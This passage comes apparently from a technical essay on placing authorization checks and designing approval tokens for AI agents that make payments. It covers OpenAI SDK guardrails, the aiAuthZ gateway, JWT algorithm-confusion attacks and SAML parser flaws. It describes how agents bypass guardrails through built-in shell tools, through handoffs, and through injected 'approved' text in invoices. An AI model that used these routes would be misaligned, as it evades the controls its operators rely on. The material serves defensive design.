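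Four years later, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) described attacks on three systems that place checks, called wrappers, around system calls. The wrapper and the kernel each copy the file name or network address from the application's memory, and the application can change it between the two copies. Wrappers have this flaw even though they seem to meet all the requirements for a reference monitor, since they run in the protected kernel, intercept the calls and leave the kernel's own code largely alone. Of 23 wrappers supplied with one of the systems, 16 had at least one vulnerability.

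Watson classified timing gaps by the harm they cause. A value that changes between check and use makes the system carry out an operation it never approved, while a change between use and logging makes the log false. In a prerelease monitoring mode of Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, the audit trail could show a different command from the one that ran. Some wrappers replaced a forbidden value with a safe one, but the application could restore the forbidden value before the kernel read it.

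Watson's attacks succeeded every time, whether the gap was short or long. When the whole check ran in the kernel, the gap often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on his 3.2 GHz computer. When the wrapper consulted an outside process, the gap exceeded 100,000 cycles, or about 31 microseconds. Moving a payment check from another city into the payment tool may shrink the gap from 50 milliseconds to a few microseconds, but a process that can write to the record can still change the payment if the tool reads the record once to check it and again to send the payment.

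Janus closed this gap by copying the arguments into kernel memory first, then checking and using that copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of a kernel module of fewer than 2,000 lines. But copying only protects the value, and what the value refers to may still change. A file name can come to refer to a different file, just as a supplier's name can come to refer to a different account when someone edits the address book.

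Operating system developers therefore moved many checks deeper into the kernel, next to the operations they protect. By then the kernel has already identified the object a name refers to and can lock that object until the operation finishes. Linux Security Modules, a framework that lets different security policies plug into the Linux kernel, uses such internal checkpoints, called hooks. Watson notes that frameworks differ in how much they lock. TrustedBSD's framework confirms at each check that the necessary locks are in place, whereas the kauth framework can consult an outside process, and some locks cannot be held while it does so.

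Hooks inside the kernel can check the final objects, while a wrapper can check only names, but it is harder to show that hooks cover every access. A wrapper's coverage is fairly easy to establish because it sits at a single entrance. Hooks are scattered through the kernel, so someone has to show that none is missing. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger did this for parts of Linux in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002). They treated each sensitive object as unchecked until a hook had examined it, and used a program-analysis tool to report any path on which an unchecked object reached a sensitive operation. They found several possible vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable. The kernel checked an open file and then looked it up again by its number before using it, which left a gap between check and use even inside the kernel.

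### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

Checking takes time, so developers of AI agents are tempted to hide the delay by starting the agent and the check together. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this by default for checks on the user's input. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the JavaScript version, developers can turn this off by setting `runInParallel` to false. If the input fails the check, the guardrail stops the run, but the agent may already have used tools.

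Suppose the guardrail and the agent start at the same time, the guardrail takes 800 milliseconds, and the agent calls the payment tool after 600. The payment goes out 200 milliseconds before the guardrail can flag a problem. Running the two in parallel guarantees only that the guardrail can stop actions the agent has not yet taken. This is a reasonable choice if the agent only drafts text or reads files, because a late flag then wastes only a little computing time.

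With runInParallel set to false, the guardrail finishes before the model starts, so no tool can run before the verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this order when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. But the guardrail checks only what the user first typed, before the agent has found the account number, so its verdict isn't tied to a particular payment.

For that, the developer needs a tool guardrail, which runs before each call to a tool and can examine the amount and account. It applies to tools that the developer has defined as functions. According to a later version of OpenAI's documentation, it doesn't run for OpenAI's hosted tools, for the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands or edit files, or for handoffs, in which one agent passes its task to another. An agent with a shell and a usable bank credential could therefore make a payment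 without triggering the payment tool's guardrail.

Rearranging agents can also remove a check. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a developer puts a receptionist agent in front of the payment agent, the payment agent's input guardrail no longer runs, even though its configuration hasn't changed. If developers need a check on every call to a custom tool, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

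The SDK can also pause a run for human approval. If the developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run stores an approval request instead of calling the tool. The application can save the paused run and resume it after somebody decides. Approval therefore comes before the payment, but the approver may take two days to answer, so the tool needs to check the facts again when the run resumes.

Developers can often avoid most of the delay without giving up the guarantee, because the payment rule only requires the check to finish before the payment. If the agent spends three seconds reading the invoice, an 800-millisecond check of the user's request can run during that time, and the payment tool waits for both. A final check of the account and amount still has to come afterwards, since those details don't exist earlier.

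### Moving the decision off the agent's machine

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) proposes running an authorization gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The reason was a problem in tests with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and execute its tool calls. The runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools remained available alongside an external gateway, and the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

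In aiAuthZ, each user signs every message with their own secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use random number. By default, the gateway rejects messages whose time differs from its own by more than 300 seconds. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway checks the call against a policy covering the user's role, the tool's arguments and the number of recent calls. If an invoice contains the sentence "the finance director has approved this", the agent gains no additional authority.

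Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times and counting it as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Models tested on all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model. Kodathala acknowledges that this is expected, since the policy denied those users access to the tools. The useful result is that the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model.

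The banking test from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, is closer to the payment example. The gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but even without the gateway, no attack succeeded against either model. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%.

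These results are weak evidence about where the validator should run. Checking the same payee list inside the agent's process would have blocked the same seven calls, as long as nobody tampered with it there. Kodathala did not compare aiAuthZ with a defence that runs in the agent's process, and names that comparison as the natural next step. The measured delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds is also too short to include a trip between two machines. Kodathala cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds for a system that looks up its policy in the cloud.

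By default, the gateway only returns "allow" or "deny", and the runtime on the agent's machine executes the call. This moves the decision to a protected machine but leaves enforcement to the runtime, so an attacker who controls the runtime can ignore a denial or obtain approval for one payment and make another. Optionally, the gateway can forward approved calls itself and add the secret credentials, which the agent never holds.

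Kodathala leaves closing the other routes to whoever installs the system, and offers three aids. A program can search the runtime's configuration for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway. A network profile can make the gateway the agent's only way out. The strongest measure is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use. The paper doesn't specify what a runtime should do when the gateway is unreachable, but a runtime without the bank credential cannot pay in that case, however it is programmed.

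If a company adds a second gateway, both must share one record of the random numbers already used, just as copies of the payment tool must share their table of used tokens. Otherwise each gateway can accept the same captured message once.

### Whether the place belongs in the specification

If so much depends on placement, perhaps the specification should say where the validator runs. The best-known argument for putting a check in a particular place is in Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984). *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* uses the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but the file may still be damaged on a disk or in a computer's memory, so only comparing the stored copy with the original shows that the transfer worked. Checks along the way can save time by catching errors early, but they cannot replace this final comparison.

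"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked its packets on every link. One gateway computer occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where the link checks did not apply. Programmers who had trusted the network had to compare their damaged files with old listings by hand.

The argument implies that a gateway check on a payment cannot guarantee what the bank receives if the payment tool can still alter the record. A specification that allows the validator to run anywhere therefore seems to offer a guarantee that would not hold in some locations.

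The payment rule already excludes the bad cases, however, without mentioning a place. If the tool changes the account number after the gateway's check, the bank receives an action that nobody approved, and the binding clause fails. Naming a place would also not have helped with Next.js. "The login check runs in Middleware" was true of the self-hosted applications and of those on Vercel, and only the latter were safe. A better specification states what any placement has to achieve:

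1. Every route by which the bank can receive a payment passes through a point that refuses unapproved payments.
2. The bank receives exactly the record that the validators examined.
3. At most $G$ seconds pass between the moment a validator reads a fact that may change, such as the supplier's status, and the payment: $t_{\mathrm{execute}} - t_{\mathrm{read}} \le G$.
4. Nobody who can propose or alter a payment can change the validator, its information or the signal that it has approved.
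5. If no verdict arrives within a stated time, the payment does not go out.

The self-hosted Next.js server violated the fourth condition, and Watson's wrappers violated the second. In aiAuthZ's default arrangement, the first condition holds only if the agent's runtime can be trusted.

The end-to-end argument still restricts the engineer's choice, because in a particular system only one place may satisfy all five conditions. If the payment tool looks up the account number at the last moment, no earlier validator can meet the second condition. The engineer can often regain some freedom by dividing the work. The validators can check the complete payment wherever they have the best information, and the payment tool then only has to compare the outgoing record with the approved one at the end. Facts that change, such as the account balance, need either a fresh check at the end or a value of $G$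 that the company can tolerate.

The analogy with file transfer is also limited, because a computer that finds a damaged copy can easily request the file again, but a company may not be able to recover a payment. The equivalent check for a payment is to compare the bank statement with the list of approvals. This is a good way to discover payments that bypassed the earlier check, but only after the money has gone. The company therefore needs to enforce the conditions at the last point where anyone can refuse the payment, which comes before the true end, and use the bank statement to find out whether it missed a route.

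## How the approval token is represented

Wherever the validators run, their approval usually reaches the payment tool as a validation token. Engineers change the token's format for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding a database lookup or integrating with the company's login system. The payment rule permits any format, but every format depends on the surrounding software to satisfy the rule, and what that software must do varies by format.

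### What a token has to provide

A token for the 500-euro payment has to support the four guarantees in the payment rule: binding, expiry, single use and revocation. It also has to provide two things that the rule doesn't mention:

- **Authenticity.** Only the approval service can have created the token. The Next.js header lacked this.
- **Intended recipient.** The token works only at the payment tool for which the approval service issued it. Suppose the company also runs a test copy of its payment system, where staff approve everything. If the real tool accepts tokens from the test system, a practice approval releases real money. Binding doesn't help, because the test payment may have exactly the same record as a real one.

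A payment tool can check a token's authenticity, binding, recipient and expiry using only the token, the payment record, a key and a clock. To enforce single use and revocation, it must also consult a record of which tokens have been used or revoked. A token's bytes don't change when it is used or revoked, so without that record the tool would keep accepting it until it expired.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, the researchers compared two systems they had built. One sends the payment tool an authenticated document with the full terms of the approval, and the other sends only a reference to a database entry. Both used the same database and the same rules for changing it. On 282 high-risk actions, neither system allowed a duplicate when an agent asked for a fresh token, when eight programs tried to use one approval together, or when a program crashed and retried. These results support the researchers'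 conclusion that the protection comes from the stored record, not the form of the token, although equal results were to be expected from two systems with the same database.

The researchers also measured how often agents repeat a proposal when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They tested agents from three model families on the 282 actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions of each, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs overall, and in 58% of those where the acknowledgement had been lost. A simple system that remembered only which tokens had been used issued a new token every time. Because it was built to do so, the experiment shows how often agents repeat a proposal, not how often real companies' approval services would issue another token.

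### Four formats

The table shows where each format gets the six properties.

| Property | Opaque reference | JSON Web Token | Macaroon | Signed commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | A random string that nobody can guess | A signature or keyed code | A chain of keyed codes | A signature |
| Binding | The payment record in the database | An added field with a hash of the payment | An added restriction with a hash of the payment | A hash of the committed files, which must include the payment record |
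| Recipient | An added database column | A standard field, if the tool checks it | An added restriction | An added line in the payment file |
| Expiry | An added database column | A standard field, if the tool checks it | An added restriction | An added line in the payment file |
| Single use | A status in the database | An added list of used identifiers | An added list of used identifiers | An added list of executed commits |
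| Revocation | A status in the database | An added list or lookup | An added list or lookup | A later commit, if the tool reads it |

An agent that holds an *opaque reference* learns nothing from it about the supplier's account. But anyone who copies the reference can present it, so the payment tool must also authenticate itself to the database, and the database entry must specify which tool may use the reference. No payment can go out while the database is down.

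A *JSON Web Token* is a short text with a header, a set of statements called claims, and usually a signature. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines it as a compact way to transfer claims between two parties. The format has standard fields for the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time, but none for the exact payment, so the company has to add one. It also has a field for a unique identifier, which Jones and colleagues write "can be used to prevent the JWT from being replayed". This works only if the payment tool stores the identifier and refuses it the next time.

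*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) gives guidance on using these tokens safely. It is published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. A draft of 21 August 2026 with the same title (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) is intended to replace it. If one issuer serves several applications, the draft requires every token to identify its intended recipient and every application to reject tokens meant for another. This also stops an application that legitimately receives a token from using it at another application.

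If one service signs both login tokens and payment approvals with the same key, a payment tool that checks only the signature and issuer might accept an employee's login token as an approval. The draft requires validation rules that prevent one kind of token from being accepted as another, and recommends that new kinds of token include their type in the header. Using separate keys or separate sets of required claims for each kind also works.

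A *macaroon* is a token to which its holder can add restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues introduced the format in 2014. The approval service takes an identifier $n$ and computes a keyed code from it with a secret key $K$. Each restriction $c_i$ then goes into another keyed code, with the previous code as the key:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{MAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The holder gets $n$, the restrictions and only the last code. The holder can add a restriction with one more computation but can't remove one, because that would require the previous code, which can't be worked out from the last. A payment tool that has $K$ recomputes the whole chain and checks every restriction. An agent can therefore pass a subagent a token that expires in two minutes without contacting the approval service.

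This flexibility creates new risks. If the approval service issues a macaroon for "any supplier payment" and relies on the agent to restrict it to 500 euros, the agent still has the unrestricted macaroon. A payment tool must also reject any macaroon with a restriction it doesn't recognize. Otherwise an old version of the tool may skip a new restriction such as "only if the supplier is not suspended". Every tool that checks macaroons this way has $K$ and could also create them, so an attacker who breaks into a payment tool can approve payments as well as make them.

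Another problem is that an agent can give two subagents differently restricted copies of one macaroon. The copies end in different codes but share the identifier $n$, so the list of used tokens has to contain $n$. If it contains the final codes instead, both subagents can pay. Wu notes that macaroons attach restrictions to a credential but don't prescribe a life cycle for redeeming it. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, delegation reserves part of the original approval's budget, so a parent and a child agent can't both spend the same 500 euros.

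A *signed commit*, which Prifti and colleagues accept as an alternative to a token, suits software better than payments. In Git, the most common system for recording changes to code, a commit contains a hash that covers every file in the project and the hashes of the commits before it. Signing the commit binds the approver to those exact contents and their history. But the commit doesn't limit where, when or how often somebody may act on it. This is often tolerable for software because installing the same version twice usually changes nothing. The main danger is that an attacker installs an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid.

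The company could approve a payment this way by committing a file with the complete payment record, the recipient and an expiry time. The payment tool would keep a list of the commits it has executed. The company would withdraw an approval by adding another commit, so the tool would have to read the latest state of the repository before it pays. The company must also configure the repository to stop people from deleting the withdrawal, because Git allows deletion by default.

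### How long a withdrawn approval keeps working

Suppose the approval service issues a signed token at 10:00 that is valid for 15 minutes, and a clerk revokes it at 10:02. If the payment tool checks only the signature and the expiry time, the token remains usable for another 13 minutes.

The tool can ask the approval service whether the token is still good. To reduce traffic, it may reuse each answer for up to 60 seconds. In the worst case it asks just before 10:02, hears that the token is good, and keeps accepting it until just before 10:03. In general, if a token lasts $L$, someone revokes it at age $r$, and the tool relies on information that is at most $C$ old, the token can be used after revocation for at most

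$$\min(L - r,\ C).$$

Here that is the smaller of 13 minutes and 60 seconds. Delays from multiple copies add up, so if the approval service itself reads from a backup database that runs 30 seconds behind, $C$ is 90 seconds. The formula applies to opaque references too. They allow immediate revocation only if the tool looks them up every time, so adding a cache to speed up the lookup changes the guarantee even though the token stays the same.

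The company could instead shorten the token's life to one minute and let agents renew it while the approval stands. A revoked token would then work for at most 60 more seconds, even if the payment tool never checks for revocation, provided the approval service checks at every renewal. With 1,000 open approvals, this takes 1,000 new signatures a minute. If three payment tools each downloaded a revocation list once a minute instead, they would make three requests a minute.

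Renewal can also break single use. Over 15 minutes, one approval produces 15 one-minute tokens. If each token has its own identifier and the payment tool keeps a list of used identifiers, the tool would treat all 15 as unused, and the supplier could be paid 15 times, for a total of 7,500 euros. The renewed tokens must all carry the original approval's identifier, and the tool must count uses of that identifier.

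None of this determines what happens when a revocation and a payment arrive together. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* handles both in one database. An approval starts as "issued", becomes "prepared" when the tool claims it, and becomes "committed" once the payment service returns a receipt. It can be revoked only while it is "issued". In 28,200 races between the two operations, half with each form of token, the researchers found no revoked approval that led to an action.

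Under this rule, a payment can go out long after someone tries to revoke it. Suppose the payment tool prepares the payment at 10:02 and crashes before sending it, the clerk tries to revoke at 10:03, and the tool restarts at 11:02. The revocation came too late, so recovery continues and the tool sends the payment. If the company's policy counts pressing the button as revocation, the company needs a time limit on recovery or a way to cancel a prepared payment that has definitely not been sent.

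### One approval at three servers

A company may run three copies of its payment tool so that payments continue if one fails. If each copy keeps its own list of used tokens, each can accept the same token once. An approval for one payment of 500 euros can then result in three payments, 1,500 euros in total, while each copy's log shows a single correct payment.

The usual fix is for all three servers to share a table of used tokens that rejects duplicates. Each server has to insert the approval's identifier into one authoritative copy of the table before it pays. If the servers write to separate copies that exchange updates every 200 milliseconds, an agent could send the same request to all three at once and be paid by each before the copies update.

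The company can also name one server as the recipient of each approval. The separate lists are then enough, because the other two servers refuse the token. If the named server fails, its approvals can move to another server only if its list of used approvals moves with them.

Deleting tokens' identifiers as soon as the tokens expire is safe only if the servers' clocks agree. If the clocks can differ by up to 20 seconds, a server whose clock is ahead may delete an identifier while another server would still accept the token. If the servers share a table, keeping each identifier for 20 seconds after its token expires prevents this.

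A shared table doesn't handle the case where the bank receives the payment but its reply is lost. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* deals with this by computing a key from the approval's database identifier, the number of the permitted use and the name of the tool. The payment tool sends this key with every attempt, and a bank that stores keys returns its earlier answer instead of paying again. The researchers killed and restarted the system 12,000 times, at twelve points in the process, and found no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service stored keys. Duplicates appeared when the service didn't store them, and the company can't prevent this by changing the token format.

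### Letting the sender choose the test

All of these checks assume that the token is genuine. The header of a JSON Web Token names the algorithm that the issuer used to sign it, so that issuers can adopt better algorithms over time. Some libraries checked the signature with whichever algorithm the header named. But anyone can write a header, so an attacker could choose how these libraries checked a forged token.

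The simplest attack changes the algorithm name in the header to "none", a legal value for tokens that need no signature. Some libraries then accepted the token without checking anything. Others blocked only the exact spelling "none" but ignored case when they read the header, so they accepted "noNE" as an unsigned token.

A subtler attack exploits the difference between two algorithms. With RS256, the issuer signs with a private key and everyone else checks the signature with a public one. With HS256, the same secret key both creates and checks a code. If an attacker changed "RS256" to "HS256" in the header, some libraries used the public key as the HS256 secret. Because that key is public, the attacker could compute a matching code for any claims. Both algorithms worked as designed, but the assumption that only the approval service can create a token that the payment tool accepts was false.

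In their draft, Sheffer and colleagues address this by having the application, rather than the token, determine which algorithms are permitted. Each key belongs to exactly one algorithm, and the library must check both the permitted list and the key's algorithm when it uses the key. They advise libraries to list allowed algorithms rather than forbidden ones, because nobody can anticipate every dangerous spelling. Libraries may accept "none" only if the calling program explicitly requests it.

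The draft also covers a confusion between encryption and signing that the 2020 guidance did not. Some tokens are encrypted so that only the recipient can read them. If the encryption uses the recipient's public key, anyone can produce one, so successful decryption doesn't show who wrote it. Some applications treated successful decryption as if it were a valid signature.

These mistakes are easy to make during an upgrade. Suppose the company moves from HS256 to RS256 so that its payment tools can check approvals but no longer create them. During the changeover, the tools may accept both algorithms. If the software stores "the key" in one place and takes the algorithm from the token's header, the upgrade itself creates the vulnerability. Keeping two separate keys, each tied to its algorithm, avoids this.

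### One text, two amounts

A gateway and a payment tool can read the same request differently, and a genuine token with a correct hash doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent sends this request in JSON, a common text format for data:

`{"invoice": "117", "amount": 50, "amount": 5000}`

The JSON standard advises against repeated names but doesn't forbid them, and programs handle them differently. If "amount" appears twice, the validator may keep the first value and approve a payment of 50 euros, while the payment service keeps the last and sends 5,000. If the token contains a hash of the text, the hash still matches because the text never changed, but the trace breaks the binding clause. A language model used as a validator may take either amount or both into account.

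Part of the remedy is a canonical form. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON. The scheme, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, is informational and not an official internet standard. It works in these steps:

1. Check that the data meets stricter rules than ordinary JSON. In particular, no name may appear twice in an object.
2. Remove the spaces between elements.
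3. Write every number and text string in one fixed way, so that 500.00 and 5e2 both become 500.
4. Sort the fields by name, including those inside nested objects, but leave lists in their original order.
5. Encode the result in UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes.

Under the scheme, two requests that differ only in spacing, field order or number format produce the same bytes and therefore the same hash. The scheme also requires programs to reject any request that contains two amounts.

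However, a program has to reject repeated fields while it reads the text. Many JSON readers silently keep one of two repeated fields, so the resulting object has only one amount, and a canonicalizer that starts from this object can't detect the repetition. Rundgren and colleagues' sample code works on objects that have already been parsed, so it relies on an earlier step to catch repetitions.

Numbers need similar care because the scheme stores them in a format that represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 quadrillion. If a request contains the supplier account number 9007199254740993 as a number, a typical program reads it as 9007199254740992, which may be someone else's account. The two accounts then have the same canonical form and the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as text strings, which avoids the rounding. However, the scheme doesn't unify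 different encodings of the same visible character, so two copies of the name "Müller" can look identical on screen and have different hashes. A missed match like this is safer than a false match when checking an approval, because the payment tool refuses a payment it should have made, but it is more dangerous when checking a list of banned suppliers, because a banned supplier can go undetected.

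With a canonical form $C$ and a hash function $H$, the validator should read the text into a payment record $a$, check that record, and approve $H(C(a))$. The payment tool reads its own copy of the request into a record $a'$ and pays only if

$$H(C(a')) = H(C(a)).$$

In the example, $a$ has an amount of 50 and $a'$ an amount of 5,000. The hashes differ, so the tool rejects the request even if neither program checks for repeated fields. This works because both hashes are computed from the parsed values rather than the raw input.

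The company can also discard the original text. After the check, the validator writes its record $a$ in canonical form and sends that to the payment tool, which never receives the second amount. This prevents the disagreement instead of detecting it, and gives an attacker less room to exploit unusual text. The hash is still useful because another program might alter the record on the way. If the payment tool then translates the record into the bank's message format, the amount can also change during that translation, which the hash doesn't cover.

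Two differently worded actions can have the same effect but different canonical forms. For example, an agent that has approval to "pay invoice 117" may get a second approval if it retries with "pay 500 euros to the supplier of invoice 117". *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* therefore adds rules for each tool that specify which calls have the same effect. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, the rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9% and never treated two different actions as the same. With only 324 pairs of different actions, the true rate of false matches could still be close to 1%, even if the pairs are typical of real requests.

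Units and labels can also be wrong. If the validator takes 500 to mean euros and the payment tool takes it to mean cents, both have the same record and the same hash, but the supplier gets 5 euros instead of 500. Including the data format's version number in the approval helps if each version defines its units. But a valid signature doesn't make the signed information correct. When the researchers incorrectly labelled tools that cause lasting changes as "read-only", their system allowed the unsafe action in 9,302 of 9,584 test cases, although every label was properly authenticated.

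### Two readers inside one program

The two readings can also happen within a single program. ruby-saml is a library that lets applications accept logins from a company's central login service. It uses SAML, an older standard in which the login service sends a signed statement of who the user is. The statement usually travels through the user's browser, so the application depends on the signature to detect changes.

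In SAML, the login service hashes its statement about the user, puts the hash in a separate block, and signs that block. The application must check that the signature matches the block and that the hash matches the statement. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explained in March 2025 that ruby-saml used two different parsers during these checks, and that an attacker could write a document in which each parser found a different signature block. The library checked the signature against one block and the statement against the hash from the other, so both checks passed even though the signature didn't cover the statement. An attacker with a single valid signature from the login service, for instance from their own ordinary account, could log in as any user.

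GitHub found the flaw while considering whether to replace its own SAML software with ruby-saml. It had invited outside researchers to attack test systems that used the library, and its security team reviewed the code. One researcher from each group noticed the two readers. The second working attack, in November 2024, made the planned defence against the first useless. The developers released a fixed version, 1.18.0, in March 2025.

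That version still contained both readers, because removing one would have broken other software. According to GitHub, the deeper fault was that the two checks weren't connected. Even with two readers, the library would have been safe from this attack if it had taken the hash from the same block whose signature it had just verified. An application should also take the user's name only from the part it verified. The same advice applies to payments. If a tool verifies the token but then reads the amount from the original request, the signature protects an amount the tool doesn't use.

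JSON Web Tokens have a similar weakness when a library accepts two notations for signed messages. An application may read the token in one notation to verify the signature, then read it in the other to extract the claims, and so use claims nobody signed. The 2026 draft tells applications to reject any token with characters that don't belong in the standard notation, such as braces and quotation marks.

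More faults in SAML software followed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reports that an earlier repair of ruby-saml was incomplete, and that the two readers still produced different structures from the same document in versions up to 1.12.4. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) describes a different fault in the same versions. The program that produced the canonical form could return an empty text when it received an invalid document, and ruby-saml hashed that text as usual. Every document that failed this way therefore had the same hash, so the hash no longer tied the signature to a particular statement. Version 1.18.0 fixes both faults.

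The canonicalization fault was in libxml2, which many programs share. SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025) reported in December that a bug in libxml2 also let attackers forge logins in SimpleSAMLphp, which is written in another programming language. A company that ran both products to avoid depending on either would still have depended on libxml2. To fail closed, a payment approval program must stop before computing a hash if it can't produce the canonical form. Rundgren and colleagues have the same rule for JSON, where an application must abort if reading the data, checking it or verifying the signature fails.

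### Changing the format while approvals are open

Changing formats can break the payment rule even if both formats are sound. Suppose the company switches from opaque references to JSON Web Tokens at noon, and its payment tools accept both until 12:15 so that open approvals remain usable. An agent submits the 500-euro payment with a reference it received at 11:58, but gets no answer from the bank. At 12:01 it requests another token, receives a JSON Web Token for the same approval, and submits the payment again. The old database tracks only references and the new list of identifiers tracks only JSON Web Tokens, so both payments go through and the supplier receives 1,000 euros.

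To prevent this, both formats must carry the same identifier for the underlying approval, and that identifier must be claimed in the same table whichever format is used. The key that the payment tool sends to the bank must also stay the same. If the new software computes the key from a new identifier, the bank will treat a retry as a new payment. The company can avoid running two formats at once if it stops issuing references at noon and starts issuing the new tokens at 12:15, but it can't issue approvals during those 15 minutes. It still has to carry over any payment whose outcome is unknown, because a token's expiry doesn't show whether the bank paid.

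Changing the canonical form is less dangerous. If the new software writes amounts as text strings instead of numbers, hashes from before noon no longer match and the tools refuse those payments. An engineer may let the tools try both forms so that these payments go through. That is safe only if a tool reads the request once and computes both hashes from the same record. Reading the text twice with different software would recreate the fault in ruby-saml.

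Sheffer and colleagues point out that tools which suddenly require a type in the token header will reject tokens from older issuers. For existing systems, they suggest accepting tokens without a type but rejecting those with the wrong one. This keeps old approvals working, but the tools could still accept any untyped login token that resembles an approval. The company should therefore set a date after which its tools refuse untyped tokens. Approvals last only 15 minutes, so that date can be the day of the change.

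## Replaced components and rules that nobody had written down

An engineer who changes a token's format can check the new tokens against each clause of the payment rule, but the rule covers only what its writers thought of. The old component may also have behaved in ways the rule never required. Other people may rely on that behavior, so a replacement can satisfy every clause and still cause a failure.

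### How people come to rely on unwritten behaviour

Suppose the company's old payment service handles one request at a time, so payments go out in the order the validators approved them, although the payment rule doesn't require this. A clerk in accounts writes a program to find invoices that a supplier has sent twice under different numbers. Such invoices usually arrive together, so the program compares each payment only with the one before it. This works for years, until the company installs a faster service that handles eight requests at once. The new service follows the payment rule, but the two payments for a duplicated invoice are no longer next to each other in the record, so the program misses them.

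The subset argument for refinement doesn't help here. Let $O$ be the set of traces of the old service, $N$ that of the new one, and $Q$ the traces on which the clerk's program works. With $S$ again standing for the traces that the specification allows,

$$O \subseteq S, \qquad N \subseteq S, \qquad O \subseteq Q, \qquad\text{but}\qquad S \not\subseteq Q.$$

Without $S \subseteq Q$, nothing here implies $N \subseteq Q$.

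The clerk didn't knowingly take a risk. Watching a system is quicker than reading its specification, and the specification didn't cover the order of payments anyway. Testing the program against the old service could only confirm that it worked. Programmers call this pattern Hyrum's law, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. The law is that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, documented or not.

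### Bitcoin's database locks

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a record of the payments. Miners gather new payments into blocks and add the blocks to a chain. Every node checks each new block, and if two valid chains compete, it follows the one that took more computing work to produce. This prevents people from spending the same coins twice, provided all nodes agree on which blocks are valid.

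In early 2013 that agreement also depended on a database setting. Versions of the software before 0.8 used Berkeley DB, a database that locks parts of its file while a program works on them. The program has to set the maximum number of locks in advance, and Bitcoin set it to 10,000, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin network shaken by blockchain fork* (2013). If a block needed more locks than that, the database failed and the node rejected the block, although nobody had intended the setting as a rule about valid blocks.

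Version 0.8 replaced Berkeley DB with LevelDB, which did not have the same limit. In March 2013 a miner produced a block that affected more than 5,000 transactions. Nodes with version 0.8 accepted it, but some older nodes ran out of locks and rejected it, so the chain split in two. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) explains that about 60% of the mining power was on the chain with the large block. The split could not end by itself, because the affected older nodes would never accept that chain and their own was growing more slowly. Two large groups of miners, BTCGuild and Slush, went back to version 0.7 at considerable cost to themselves. This put the majority behind the chain without the block, and the 0.8 nodes then switched to it. During the split, somebody spent a large sum twice, apparently just to see whether it was possible.

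The accidental rule varied among the old nodes, because the number of locks a block needs depends on how each node's database file is arranged on disk. Andresen points out that one 0.7.2 node could in theory create a block that other 0.7.2 nodes could not validate. On the morning after the split, Hearn (2013), in *Warning*, a message to the developers' mailing list, was still asking whether only some 0.7 nodes had run out of locks. The developers of 0.8 therefore had no single old behaviour that they could have copied to avoid the problem.

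Tests had missed this because blocks of the maximum size had gone through on the test network, and nobody had realized that a smaller block might need more locks. Until version 0.7, unmodified mining software also kept the blocks it created below 500,000 bytes, and miners were encouraged to raise their limit only in the week before the split.

A warning had come a year earlier in *Large blockchain re-orgs can fail* (gavinandresen, 2012), a bug report about nodes that ran out of locks while switching from one chain to another. Another developer couldn't reproduce the failure and noted that some nodes had made the same switch without trouble. The report proposed more locks and smaller database transactions, which would have been sensible for an ordinary capacity problem, and the developers closed it after two days. Even the first published post-mortem explained only that LevelDB needed no such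 setting. luke-jr (2016) added the statement that the limit had implicitly become a "network consensus rule" when revising *bip-0050* in February 2016.

A specification could have excluded the accidental rule in one sentence: *Whether a block is valid depends only on its contents and on the blocks before it.* Under that rule, a node that runs out of locks has not determined whether the block is valid, so it should stop and report the problem instead of treating the block as invalid. Failing closed protects a payment tool, because a refused payment does little harm to anyone else. But a Bitcoin node that refuses a valid block stops following the shared record that protection against double spending depends on.

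To make new and old nodes agree again, the developers first wrote the accidental rule into version 0.8.1, which for two months rejected blocks that would probably need more than 10,000 locks. They also released a patch that raised the limit to 537,000 for older versions, and repeatedly alerted their users. On 16 August 2013 the main network accepted a block that unpatched nodes could not process, and those nodes dropped off the network.

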